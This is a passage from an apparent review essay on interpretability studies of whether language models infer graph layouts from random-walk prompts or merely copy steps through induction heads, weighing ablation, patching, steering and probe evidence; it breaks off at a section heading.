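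A prompt can also give the same words two conflicting layouts. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) arranged 16 words on both a grid and a ring, then mixed 100-token stretches of walks on each. When each layout made up half of a 1,400-token prompt, Llama's hidden states appeared to contain both, in separate, perpendicular sets of dimensions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying local steps would instead have produced a single blend of the two.

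The plots are suggestive, but principal components are always perpendicular, so finding the layouts in perpendicular components is little evidence of how the model separates them. The researchers leave measuring how well the dimensions match each graph to future work. For the ring, normalised energy rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with a long one, although the ring had become easier to see in the plots and a better match should lower the energy. The rise is small compared with the reported spread of 0.076, but it doesn't support the claim that the geometry improved along with the predictions.

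### Straighter paths on a larger grid

Hosseini and colleagues asked whether a model's path through a sequence becomes straighter as it learns the graph. They gave Gemma 2 27B random walks on a 6 × 6 grid of 36 words, then measured its response to five-word test walks. The test walks followed the grid's links, but no four-word stretch of them had appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers put the test walks either within the first 64 tokens or near the end of a prompt of up to 1,024 tokens.

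The model gave neighbours and non-neighbours similar logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) when it had little context, but clearly favoured neighbours when it had more. The path through the test walk also became straighter in the middle layers, by 0.75 standard deviations. If the straightness scores for early and late test walks both follow a bell curve, a walk late in the prompt would be straighter than an early one about 70% of the time. The paths spread over fewer dimensions and stretched further along their main direction.

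To test whether the model was copying, Hosseini and colleagues added a condition in which the test walk had already appeared once, near the start of the prompt. This made almost no difference to the logits of neighbours (d = 0.10) or to straightening (d = 0.007). They take this as a sign that the model uses a learned representation of the graph rather than relying on copying alone.

The control is weaker than it looks, because the model could copy one step at a time. A 6 × 6 grid has 60 links, or 120 possible steps counting both directions, so each step occurs about eight times on average in a walk of about 1,000 tokens. Although the test walks were new as wholes, the model had probably seen nearly every step in them several times. With one more copy of the walk, the model would see each step only once more, which would barely help if it were copying steps.

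Hosseini and colleagues also compared straightening with prediction at five prompt lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Average straightening correlated at 0.87 with the gap between the logits of neighbours and non-neighbours, and at 0.99 with the logits of neighbours alone. With only five points, 0.87 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Almost any two quantities that rise with prompt length would correlate strongly. It would be more informative to hold the length fixed and test whether the model predicts better on walks with straighter paths.

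Straightening also differs from the map-like layout that Park and colleagues found. In plots of Gemma's hidden states, the grid was clearest at layer 44 of 46, while the straightening analysis focused on layers 15 to 25. The two may reflect different stages of processing, so a result about one need not apply to the other.

### Steps the model has never seen

A second experiment gives stronger evidence against simple copying. Hosseini and colleagues built a 4 × 4 grid whose nodes were hidden categories, such as nature, animals and food, each with four words. The walk moved between categories, but the prompt showed only a random word from each category visited. They then left out some steps between particular words. For example, "horse" might never follow "rain" in a prompt, even though other animals followed "rain" and "horse" followed other nature words.

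With long prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the model favoured the right words even for steps the researchers had withheld. It did much better than with short prompts (d = 2.2), though still not as well as on steps that had not been withheld. The paths also straightened by 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 when nothing was withheld.

A mechanism that only repeated exact word pairs could not do this. But the model might not need the hidden grid either, because the words in each category have similar ordinary meanings. After "rain", it could find earlier words with similar hidden states, such as "cloud", and predict whatever followed them. In a full-length prompt, each step from one category to a particular neighbouring category occurs about 40 times, so the model would have many examples to copy. It would then be generalising, but by using word meanings it already had.

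Using unrelated words in each category would make the test harder, because the model would have to learn from the walk alone that words like "rain" and "spoon" share a position. Withholding every step between two neighbouring categories would make it harder still, since the model could infer the link only from the shape of the rest of the grid.

### When straightening and success come apart

The same researchers found a different pattern in prompts made of separate questions and answers. In one task, the prompt gave eight countries with their capitals and then asked for another capital. The researchers looked only at prompts the model answered correctly, and separately measured the question, the answer and the formatting between them.

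The path through the question became much less straight after the first example (d = 2.18) and then changed little. Only the path through the formatting straightened steadily. In tasks such as choosing the last of five words, the straightness of the path through the answer changed in one direction and then reversed.

Riddles with five answer options gave a similar result. When the prompt included eight solved riddles rather than none, the path through the options was much straighter (d = 1.8), but the path through the answer was less straight (d = 1.0). The path through the riddle itself did not change reliably.

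Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several ways of learning from a prompt, and that only some of them straighten the path. This seems reasonable for the capitals, because the model answered correctly even though the path did not straighten at the answer. A researcher who took straightening as a general sign of learning would have missed the model's success on the answers and been misled by the formatting, which became more predictable only because it repeated.

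The experiments leave some doubt about the answers. An answer such as "Riga" is very short, and measuring one turn takes three tokens, so there is little path to measure. Hosseini and colleagues also looked only at correct answers, so they could not compare successes with failures on the capitals. They did not alter the hidden states either, so even on the grid their results cannot show that a straighter path helps the model predict.

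### Moving through an existing arrangement

Hidden states can also change in an orderly way without any word getting a new role. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a version of Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate them after each sentence for six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered after he rescued the creatures trapped there.

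Bigelow and colleagues then compared the distances between the six emotions in two maps, one made from the ratings and one from the hidden states. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92, and those in the ratings map also closely matched distances from human judgements of emotion words. The emotions kept roughly the same arrangement while the story changed the model's position within it. In the graph-tracing task, the prompt changes the arrangement itself. To show that a model has learned new roles, a researcher therefore has to show that the distances between the words have changed to fit relations found only in the prompt, not just that the model's position moves sensibly as the text unfolds.

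The study also included six concepts with no obvious relation to one another. Their map had no clear structure, but linear probes predicted the model's ratings with a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly as low as the 0.09 for the emotions. The information a model needs for its answers can therefore be easy to read from its hidden states even when the concepts do not form a recognisable shape.

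## Testing whether the rearranged geometry drives the prediction

The model might use the new layout of its hidden states to predict the next word, or the layout might be a by-product of some other method. Plots and energy scores only describe the hidden states, so they can't show which is true. Researchers have to interfere with the model as it runs. They can switch off attention heads, erase part of a hidden state, or replace a hidden state with one from another prompt, and then check whether the predictions change.

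### How copying solves the task

The main rival to the map explanation is the induction circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers can continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Suppose that a walk along the corridor has gone "coffee epoch tea age tea epoch coffee epoch tea", and the model has to predict the next word. Copying takes three steps:

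1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the word before it and adds information about that word to the current hidden state. "Age" and the second "epoch" both came straight after "tea", so their hidden states now carry a tag that means "came after tea".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final "tea" searches for that tag and finds those two words.
3. The induction head copies "age" and "epoch" into the final hidden state, which makes both more likely as the next word.

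Both answers are right, because the tea room lies between the other two. The circuit can't return a wrong word here, since a random walk only moves between neighbours. As the walk continues, the head can spread its attention over everything that has followed "tea" so far. Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit like this in their small transformers. The circuit doesn't need to represent that coffee is two rooms from tea, or that the rooms form a row.

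Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because Llama's accuracy did not follow the curves they had calculated for copying. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on other models with more realistic curves. They counted how often the current word in the actual walks had already been followed by another word at least once or at least twice. They treat these curves as marking when copying becomes possible, not as a limit on what a model can learn about the graph, so a score below the curves does not rule out copying.

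Whether Llama copies in the graph-tracing task also has to be tested on Llama. Olsson and colleagues switched heads off in small attention-only models and showed that induction heads account for most of those models' in-context learning. Their evidence that the same is true of large models was mainly correlational, and Sahin, Feucht and Wendler (2025) note that later research has found other components working alongside induction heads.

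### Switching off attention heads

Andy Arditi ran that test in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. To find which of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads might copy, he gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again. A head got a high induction score if, in the second half, it attended to the token that had followed the current token in the first half. It got a high previous-token score if it attended to the token immediately before the current one.

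He then set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero, a method called ablation, while the model read random walks on the 4 × 4 grid. As a control, he switched off 32 heads at random from outside the top 32 of both lists, and repeated this with four different sets. The approximate results were:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy late in the prompt | Grid in the plot of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
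| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Lost |

Picking one of the 16 words at random would score about 0.20, so removing either group of heads destroyed most of the model's ability to do the task. The control shows that losing 32 heads was not enough on its own to cause this damage.

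When Arditi removed the induction heads, the grid-like layout remained but accuracy fell by more than half, so the layout alone is not enough for good predictions. However, nobody has shown a model that predicts well without the layout. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed both the layout and the accuracy. This result fits both explanations, because the model lost the tags it would need for copying as well as the layout it would need to use as a map.

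Arditi's conference abstract claims that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance on the task, but the ablation results show only that the model needs the induction heads, not that they are sufficient. With the top 32 induction heads removed, accuracy was still about twice chance and continued to rise as the prompt grew. The weaker induction heads that remained could explain this, but so could a second mechanism. One could test the claim by switching off as many of the other heads as possible and checking whether the induction heads alone keep accuracy near 0.90.

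Heads that copy random tokens may also have other functions, so when Arditi switched off a head because it copied, he might have removed one of those as well. Kapl and colleagues studied function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a set of worked examples demonstrates. They cite earlier work in which many of these heads started out as induction heads during training.

Induction heads would make wrong predictions if they used the layout to match words loosely. Olsson and colleagues suspect that in large models these heads can look for a word similar to the current one and predict something similar to what followed it. If the layout had brought "age" close to "tea", a head at "tea" might look up what followed "age". In the corridor, only "tea" ever follows "age", so the head would wrongly predict "tea" again. The grid has the same problem, because two neighbouring words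 never share a neighbour. A model that used the layout would need another way to use it, such as predicting the words whose hidden states are closest to the current one. Park and colleagues leave the details of such a mechanism to future work.

### How mixing can draw the graph

If the model only copies, its hidden states must look like the graph for some other reason. Arditi attributes the resemblance to a previous-token head, which tags each word's hidden state with information about the preceding word. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour. The researcher then averages all the recent hidden states for "tea", some of which contain some information about "epoch" and others about "age", so the result is roughly "tea" plus the mean of its neighbours.

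A small example shows how much this can do. Take four words in a row, A–B–C–D, and give them vectors of length one at right angles to each other, so that no word starts out closer to one than to another. Then add to each vector the mean of its neighbours' vectors:

| Word | Starting vector | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, 1, ½, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, ½, 1, ½) |
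| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

At first, every pair is equally far apart. Mixing changes the squared distances as follows:

| Pair | Neighbours? | Squared distance at first | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | Yes | 2 | 0.5 |
| B–C | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| C–D | Yes | 2 | 0.5 |
| A–C | No | 2 | 2.5 |
| B–D | No | 2 | 2.5 |
| A–D | No | 2 | 4 |

The normalised energy, which is the neighbours' share of the total, falls from 6/12 = 0.50, the level expected by chance, to 2/11 = 0.18. The distance correlation after mixing is 0.97. Principal component analysis would put 91% of the variance on a single component, with the four words in the right order at 1, ½, −½ and −1. The calculation never infers anything about the path as a whole, though a researcher who saw these results in a language model might well conclude that the model had worked out the path's shape. A and D end up furthest apart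 only because they are not neighbours and have no neighbour in common, so their mixed vectors share nothing.

Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, placed on the 4 × 4 grid. The plotted points formed a shapeless cloud before mixing and a clear grid after one round. He also found signs of mixing inside Llama. When he plotted individual hidden states instead of averages, those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

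The example is much simpler than a real model, as Arditi acknowledges. A real attention head transforms the vector it copies and can pass on only part of it. A more serious problem is that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid appears clearly only after many tokens. Noisy averages could explain a short delay, until each word has appeared after all its neighbours a few times. Once the averaging window is full, simple mixing doesn't explain why the layout would keep improving.

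Yang and colleagues' theory may fill this gap, because it lets attention reach neighbours anywhere earlier in the prompt, not just the preceding word. Under their assumptions, all the hidden states for one word at a given layer settle towards a single point. At position k, their distance from that point is at most a constant divided by √k, so this upper limit is a quarter as large at the 1,600th token as at the 100th. But the theory's attention to neighbours is a generalised form of what induction heads do. If those heads build the layout, it is surprising that the grid survived when Arditi removed the top 32 of them, though perhaps the remaining heads were enough.

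### Erasing and moving the layout

A layout that arises as a by-product could still be useful to the model. Ransome tested this by erasing it. He took the first two principal components from each of ten prompts that had the same words in the same places, and combined them into three directions that captured 93.3% of their variation. He then removed those directions from Llama's hidden states as it read ten prompts of 1,500 tokens. He also tried switching off attention heads, with these results:

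| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Remove three random directions | 89.7% |
| Remove the three layout directions | 69.5% |
| Switch off the top 32 "copy heads" | 28% |
| Do both | 20% |

Ransome concludes that the copy heads are responsible for most of the prediction, and that the layout is a significant part of how they make it. This would reconcile Arditi's results with the original study. He describes 20% as barely above the 18.8% expected from guessing, but it is no better than guessing. A random walk spends more time on the central words, which have more neighbours, and allowing for that raises the chance level to 19.8%.

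Ransome is less clear about which heads he switched off. Arditi tested two groups, induction heads and previous-token heads, and Ransome's 28% is close to Arditi's result for the previous-token heads. Ransome also writes that Arditi destroyed the layout by removing induction heads, but Arditi did this by removing previous-token heads. The difference matters because, in Arditi's account, only the previous-token heads mix neighbours together.

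The fall from 89.4% to 69.5% is good evidence that the model uses something in those three directions, but it is unclear whether the model uses them as a map. Ransome chose directions in which the 16 words differ a lot, so erasing those directions may make it harder for the model to identify the current word. If mixing created the layout, the same directions also contain some of the "came after tea" tags that induction heads search for. Losing either kind of information would damage copying.

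Removing random directions does not control for this. Three random directions out of 4,096 hold less than 0.1% of a hidden state's variance on average, so removing them would hardly affect the model. A better control would remove three other directions in which the words vary just as much but do not form a grid. One could also erase the layout while forcing every head to attend to the same tokens as in a normal run. If accuracy then recovered, the erased directions must have mattered mainly because the heads used them to find earlier matches.

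Park and colleagues had tried something more specific in their original study. Instead of erasing the layout, they moved the current word to a different place in it. They took the hidden state of the last word in a prompt and changed its first two or three principal components to match the average for another word. If the model uses these components, it should now predict that other word's neighbours. They did this for every possible destination in 1,000 prompts:

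| Change to the hidden state | Grid: top prediction is a neighbour of the new word | Ring: the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Random vector | 16% | 17% |
| Two components | 57% | 61% |
| Three components | 68% | 77% |

This is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy, because damage alone would not make the model predict the neighbours of one particular word. The components help determine the answer. But moving a hidden state towards the average for "coffee" also makes the rest of the model process the current word more as if it were "coffee". An induction head could then find the word that came after "coffee" and copy it. Park and colleagues describe their method as "rather rudimentary" and claim only that the components have some causal role.

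### Swapping hidden states between two graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues kept the current word the same and changed the graph instead. They used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another and checks whether the output changes. In each pair of prompts, a "clean" walk followed one graph and a "corrupt" walk followed the other, for example a grid and a ring. Both ended on the same word, but the right next words differed. They measured which graph the model preferred by comparing logits:

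contrast = average logit of the neighbours on the clean graph − average logit of the neighbours on the corrupt graph

They then reran the corrupt prompt with the final word's hidden state from the clean run, replacing it at one layer at a time:

patching effect = (patched contrast − corrupt contrast) ÷ (clean contrast − corrupt contrast)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model's predictions favor the clean graph as strongly as they did in the clean run. Across 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, the effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

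The result at layer 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama has only 32 layers, and it computes its prediction from the final word's last hidden state. By layer 30, the clean run has probably almost finished computing that prediction, and the patch carries it over. Patching after the last layer would give an effect of exactly 1 whether the model had copied, used a map or recalled a stored table. The effect at layer 16 is more informative because half of the model's layers still had to process the patched state. Even so, induction heads in the first half could already have copied some likely next words.

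Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying with a held-out test, using only the clean graph's links that never appeared in the corrupt prompt. For these links, the contrast rose from −2.8 at layer 16 to 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. They take this as evidence that the patch helps even with links the model has not observed.

They checked only the corrupt prompt for these links, but the patched hidden state came from the clean run, whose prompt followed the clean graph. A grid of 16 words has 24 links, so a walk of 1,400 words uses each one about 58 times on average. The clean prompt almost certainly contained the "held-out" links many times, so the model could have copied the answer from it during the clean run. The test would need links that appear in neither prompt.

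### Steering with a single direction

The same researchers also used steering, which adds one fixed vector to the hidden states in many different prompts. They averaged the final hidden states from 1,000 grid prompts and subtracted the average from 1,000 ring prompts. They then added multiples of this difference to the final hidden states in new ring prompts. The effects, on the same scale as for patching and averaged over layers 20 to 28, were:

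| Multiple added | Grid-minus-ring vector | Random vector of the same length | Vector from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The controls are good. Adding a random vector of the same size barely changes the predictions, and the same is true of a vector computed after shuffling the prompts' grid and ring labels. Subtracting the real vector moves the predictions the opposite way from adding it. So Llama's hidden states differ between the two kinds of prompt along a direction that affects what the model predicts.

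However, the main result of 0.449 comes from adding the vector five times. Adding it once is enough to move the average ring state to the average grid state, but the effect is then only 0.087, so most of what makes the model's predictions differ between the graphs is not in this shared direction. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found it hard to steer predictions for particular links that the prompt had not shown.

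Part of the effect might come from how often words occur rather than from the shape of the graph. Walks on the grid visit central words twice as often as corner words, while walks on the ring visit every word equally often. If the words kept the same places from prompt to prompt, the vector could make the central words more likely, whatever the current word was. That would help the grid's score slightly, because central words are neighbours of more words. Shuffling the labels would remove this difference too, so the control can't rule out this explanation. One could check whether the vector favours the correct neighbours of each word over other words that occur equally often.

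### Does the rest of the evidence favour a map?

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that Llama both copies and infers the structure of the graph. They base this on the interventions and on the separate grid and ring layouts they found with mixed walks, which they think copying could not produce. But Arditi's example shows that the previous-token heads needed for copying can produce a graph by themselves. With mixed walks, each word's average would contain traces of both its grid and ring neighbours, and principal component analysis can sometimes separate two unrelated patterns added together. Running Arditi's calculation on both graphs at once would show whether simple mixing gives similar plots.

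The ring's normalised energy rose slightly as the prompt grew, from 0.785 to 0.828, which also counts against their account. On their version of the measure, 16 unrelated points would score about 1.07 and a perfect ring about 0.08, so both values suggest some ring structure but nothing close to a clean ring.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' last argument is that Llama needed less text to learn the ring than to learn the grid, whereas copying would treat both graphs alike. They fitted a formula in which a more complex graph starts at a disadvantage. They measured complexity as the number of bits needed to list a graph's links, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. But with only two graphs, they can't tell whether complexity or some other difference between the graphs explains the result.

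Copying might also be slower on the grid. A word has two neighbours on the ring and an average of three on the grid, so an induction head has to split the logit increase it provides among more words. Suppose that increase totals 6. Raising two words by 3 each multiplies their combined weight in the model's prediction by e³, or about 20, while raising three words by 2 each multiplies theirs by only e², or about 7. The ring could therefore be easier for a model that only copies.

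Park and colleagues' moves and Ransome's erasures are the best evidence that the model uses the layout directions. Both show that these directions affect the prediction, so the layout is probably not a useless by-product. Neither shows that the model uses distances or positions in the layout to determine which steps are possible next. Copying with the help of tags would explain nearly all the results so far, and it requires only mechanisms that researchers have already found in language models.

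### A link that the model has never seen

A better experiment would test the model on a link it could infer from the rest of the grid but could not copy. Hosseini and colleagues came close when they withheld steps between particular words, but the words in their categories had related meanings, so the model could have used those meanings to find the answer instead.

Suppose a researcher places unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid and leaves out the link between the second and third words of the top row, in both directions. The walk should visit these two words only a few times, because fifty visits to the second word without the third ever coming next would give the model good evidence that there was no link. The rest of the walk could cover the other links many times to make the shape of the grid clear.

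The researcher would then end the prompt on the second word of the top row and compare the model's probabilities for two possible next words: the third word of that row (the missing neighbour) and the word at the bottom of the second column. Along the links shown in the prompt, each is three steps from the current word by a single shortest route, and neither has ever followed it. Exact copying would therefore favour neither word, provided both have appeared equally often. A model that had inferred that the words form a grid should give the missing neighbour a higher probability.

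Repeated mixing might slightly favour one of the two because the longer routes differ. The researcher could calculate how much by running the mixing model on the same walks, and then test whether Llama's preference is larger. If it is, erasing the layout directions should remove the preference, while erasing other directions with the same variance should not. The researcher could also use these prompts for patching, as long as the link was missing from both the clean and the corrupt walk.

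If Llama showed no preference, it might still have a layout but be unable to use it to fill in a missing link. Lepori and colleagues tested a related possibility by asking models to use the layout in a different task.

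## Testing whether the structure can be used for a different task

Someone who had learned the corridor by walking along it could answer other questions about it, such as which room is two doors from coffee. Lepori and colleagues tested whether language models can do the same with a layout learned from a prompt.

They call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal part in the model's response to that context. It is inert for that context if researchers can read it from the hidden states but it plays no such part. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts unlike the one that produced it. The same layout can therefore be deployable in one task and inert in another. Interventions by Ransome and by Park and colleagues suggest that the layout directions help a model to continue a walk, so the layout is probably not inert in that task.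 It is still unclear whether the model can use the layout for anything else.

These definitions are causal, so only an intervention on the hidden states could establish that a layout is inert. Lepori and colleagues measured accuracy and geometry but did not intervene. Wrong answers don't prove that the layout is inert, because a model could use it and still answer wrongly if some other step failed.

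### Continuing a walk after an interruption

In a chat model's prompt, formatting tokens mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The first experiment had two conditions. In one, the researchers put the random walk inside the model's reply, as though the model had started writing it, so the model had to predict the next word immediately after the walk. In the other, they put the walk in the user's message and asked for the next word, so several formatting tokens came between the walk and the prediction. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on grids and lines of 16 and 25 words, with 1,000 assignments of words to positions.

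The models reliably continued the walk when it was in their own reply, but did poorly when it was in the user's message. The hidden states matched the graph about as well in both conditions, so a worse layout can't explain the difference. Walks of 1,500 words did not help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the model makes little use of the layout when a later task requires it.

Copying explains the result at least as well. When the walk is in the model's reply, the current token is the walk's last word, and an induction circuit can copy a word that followed it earlier. If the walk is in the user's message instead, the current token is a formatting marker that nothing useful has followed before, so the model would first have to retrieve the walk's last word.

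A model with a map would also have to retrieve that word to know where on the map it was. So the experiment can't distinguish a model that can't use its map from one that can't find its starting point. One could check this by leaving the walk in the user's message and putting only its last word at the start of the model's reply. If accuracy recovered, the models' only problem was finding the starting point.

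The failure also seems limited to smaller models. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next word well, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

### Two steps across a grid

The second experiment used a new task that Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling. The prompt contains a walk, then a few pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, such as "the second word is two steps below the first". The model has to apply the rule to a new word.

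Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) adapted the task in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* and included a complete item that readers can work by hand. Its 48-word walk begins "plum, tomato, plum, prune" and visits 15 of the 16 fruits on a 4 × 4 grid. The example pairs are peach → apple, lime → fig, citrus → strawberry, berry → banana, prune → tomato and lemon → cherry. The model must complete "pear →".

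1. The walk goes from lime to cherry and from cherry to fig, and one example pairs lime with fig. This suggests that the rule is two steps in a straight line, with lime, cherry and fig in a row.
2. Another example pairs lemon with cherry. Two steps back from cherry, on the far side of lime, must be lemon. The full row is lemon, lime, cherry, fig.
3. The walk shows peach beside lemon, citrus beside lime, apple beside cherry and strawberry beside fig. These four form the row above, and two more examples (peach → apple and citrus → strawberry) confirm the rule.
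4. The walk also shows pear beside lemon, berry beside lime, cucumber beside cherry and banana beside fig, which gives the row below. Two steps along from pear is cucumber.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |
| Row 2 | lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| Row 3 | pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| Row 4 | prune | plum | tomato | (not visited) |

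The walk never steps between pear and berry. The shortest route from pear to cucumber using only steps in the walk is six steps long. Copying neighbours would not produce the answer, and a solver who gets it from the layout has to fill in a missing link.

A solver can take a shortcut by elimination, because every word on a 4 × 4 grid belongs to exactly one two-step pair. The six examples use 12 words and pear is the thirteenth, which leaves cucumber, plum and the fruit that the walk never visits. Guessing among these three would be right a third of the time, or half the time if the solver ignored the unvisited fruit.

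### How well did models do?

Lepori and colleagues used a one-step and a two-step rule on every graph, and on the 5 × 5 grid they added a rule that went two steps down and one across. They usually gave ten example pairs, but gave six for the two-step rule on the 4 × 4 grid because only eight such pairs exist. They again tested 1,000 word assignments per condition.

All four open models did poorly. Their best scores on grids were about 40%, for the one-step and two-step rules on the 4 × 4 grid. For the one-step rule, picking one of the word's neighbours at random would score 53.3% on the 16-word line, 52.1% on the 25-word line, 33.3% on the 4 × 4 grid and 31.2% on the 5 × 5 grid. Also ruling out words that had already appeared as answers would raise the 4 × 4 score to about 59%. For the two-step rule on that grid, the elimination shortcut scores 33%. So 40% is little evidence that the models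 used the layout at all.

The models might have failed because they couldn't learn the rule from the examples. To test this, the researchers stated every word's position, in lines such as "Coordinates: 0 0 Item: city". Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid. These models could evidently learn the rule, but stating the coordinates also makes the task easier, because the model can take a word's coordinates, add two to one of them and find the word at the new position. A fairer comparison would list the links ("city is next to wing") and leave the model to work out the shape.

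The researchers also found that the words' hidden states fitted the graph less well in the example pairs than in the walk. They take this as a sign that the models did not carry the layout over to the new task. However, in the 4 × 4 two-step task, each word appears at most once in the examples but about three times in the last 50 words of the walk. Its average hidden state is therefore noisier in the examples, and noise raises normalised energy. The words also follow different words in the examples than in the walk. If the layout comes from attention mixing each word with the one before it, this difference should weaken the layout whether or not the model has learned a map.

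The models may have failed to connect the examples with the walk. To test this, Lepori and colleagues gave them three rounds before the question, each with a 500-word walk and three example pairs, and kept the same words in the same places on a 5 × 5 grid. The models still did badly. A longer walk did not help Gemma 3 27B either.

### Models that reason in writing

Reasoning models can also try to solve the task by writing out the links and rebuilding the grid, as in the worked item, without relying on a layout in their hidden states. Lepori and colleagues gave GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash walks of 1,500 words for grids and 1,500 pairs of neighbours for lines. Some models did reasonably well on lines with the one-step and two-step rules, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

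Both Gemini models got nearly everything right when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they had trouble recovering the layout, not using it. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but this test was lenient because a description counted as correct even if it put every word in the wrong place. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, raised their scores on the main task, but they still made errors.

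It is unclear how much the written reasoning helped. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but switching off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised its accuracy considerably. All four models date from 2025, so their scores on grids are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Solved examples from other grids

Matsutani and colleagues kept the two-step task but put up to 32 demonstrations before it, each with its own walk, example pairs and answered question. The shape of the graph stayed the same, but the fruits changed places each time, so a model could not reuse an earlier answer. The walks were only 48 to 80 words long. The researchers also left out any question whose answer came exactly two words before or after the question word in the walk, because a model could have copied that answer.

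They tested nine models on five kinds of graph, including a triangular grid and a grid whose opposite sides join up. Demonstrations improved accuracy on every graph for all six open models, which had between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. For the three sizes of Qwen3, demonstrations helped even when they came from graphs of a different shape.

Matsutani and colleagues accept that much of the improvement came from elimination. When they shuffled the final walk, which removes the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. The models had apparently learned from the demonstrations that an answer is usually a word that has not appeared in the examples.

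Elimination does not account for all of the scores. GPT-6.1 Terra reached more than 80% with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the final walk clearly lowered the scores of all three closed models (GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus), so they must have been using its order. In a separate analysis, the researchers considered only answers that were among the three words left after elimination. With demonstrations, the models chose correctly more than a third of the time, by a small margin for Llama 3.2 3B and a large one for the closed models. A third is slightly too low as a baseline, because the right answer always appeared in the walk and the other two words might not have. But the shuffled walks contained the same words, so this can't explain why shuffling lowered the closed models' scores.

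### Did demonstrations make the layout matter more?

Matsutani and colleagues looked for the layout inside the open models by training probes that placed each fruit on a plane and predicted which fruits were neighbours. They scored the probes by how often a neighbouring pair was closer together than a non-neighbouring pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At layer 20 of Qwen3 4B, on the 4 × 4 grid, the average score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. Normalised energy hardly changed either, so demonstrations had not given the model a better layout.

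The demonstrations did move the layout. At layer 36, a probe trained without demonstrations scored 0.66 on hidden states from prompts with 16 demonstrations, while a probe trained on such prompts scored 0.74. The researchers suggest that demonstrations move the layout to directions where later steps can use it more easily. To test this, they removed the probe's directions from the walk's hidden states at every layer, then trained a new probe and repeated the process, for 20 rounds. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions. This avoids a weakness of Ransome's control, whose random directions held almost nothing to remove.

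They measured how far each intervention lowered the log-probability of the right answer. A fall of 0.1 means that the probability drops by about 10%. Averaged over three Qwen3 models and five graphs, the falls were:

| Directions changed | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Layout directions | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random directions | 0.176 | 0.062 |

Matsutani and colleagues subtracted the random effect from the layout effect. The difference grew with demonstrations in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make the models use the layout more, though still only partially.

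The averages are less impressive, because removing the layout did about the same damage with demonstrations as without them. The difference between removing the layout and making random changes grew because random changes did much less damage with demonstrations. The effect of removing the layout rose in only eight of the 15 combinations, while the effect of random changes fell in all 15.

Demonstrations may make a model less sensitive to any disturbance of the walk, because it can now answer partly by elimination. If the effect of the layout holds steady while everything else matters less, the layout accounts for a larger share of what the model takes from the walk, but this doesn't show that the model uses the layout more. The best evidence for the researchers' view is that with 16 demonstrations, removing the layout did more damage than random changes in nine of the 15 combinations, compared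 with one of 15 without demonstrations. The removal was also incomplete (a new probe still scored 0.68 at layer 20 of Qwen3 4B), so the interventions may underestimate how much the layout matters.

Two other measurements are consistent with their account. With more demonstrations, the words in the example pairs fit the graph better, and when the model was about to answer, its attention shifted from the pairs towards the walk.

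### Not learned, or not called on?

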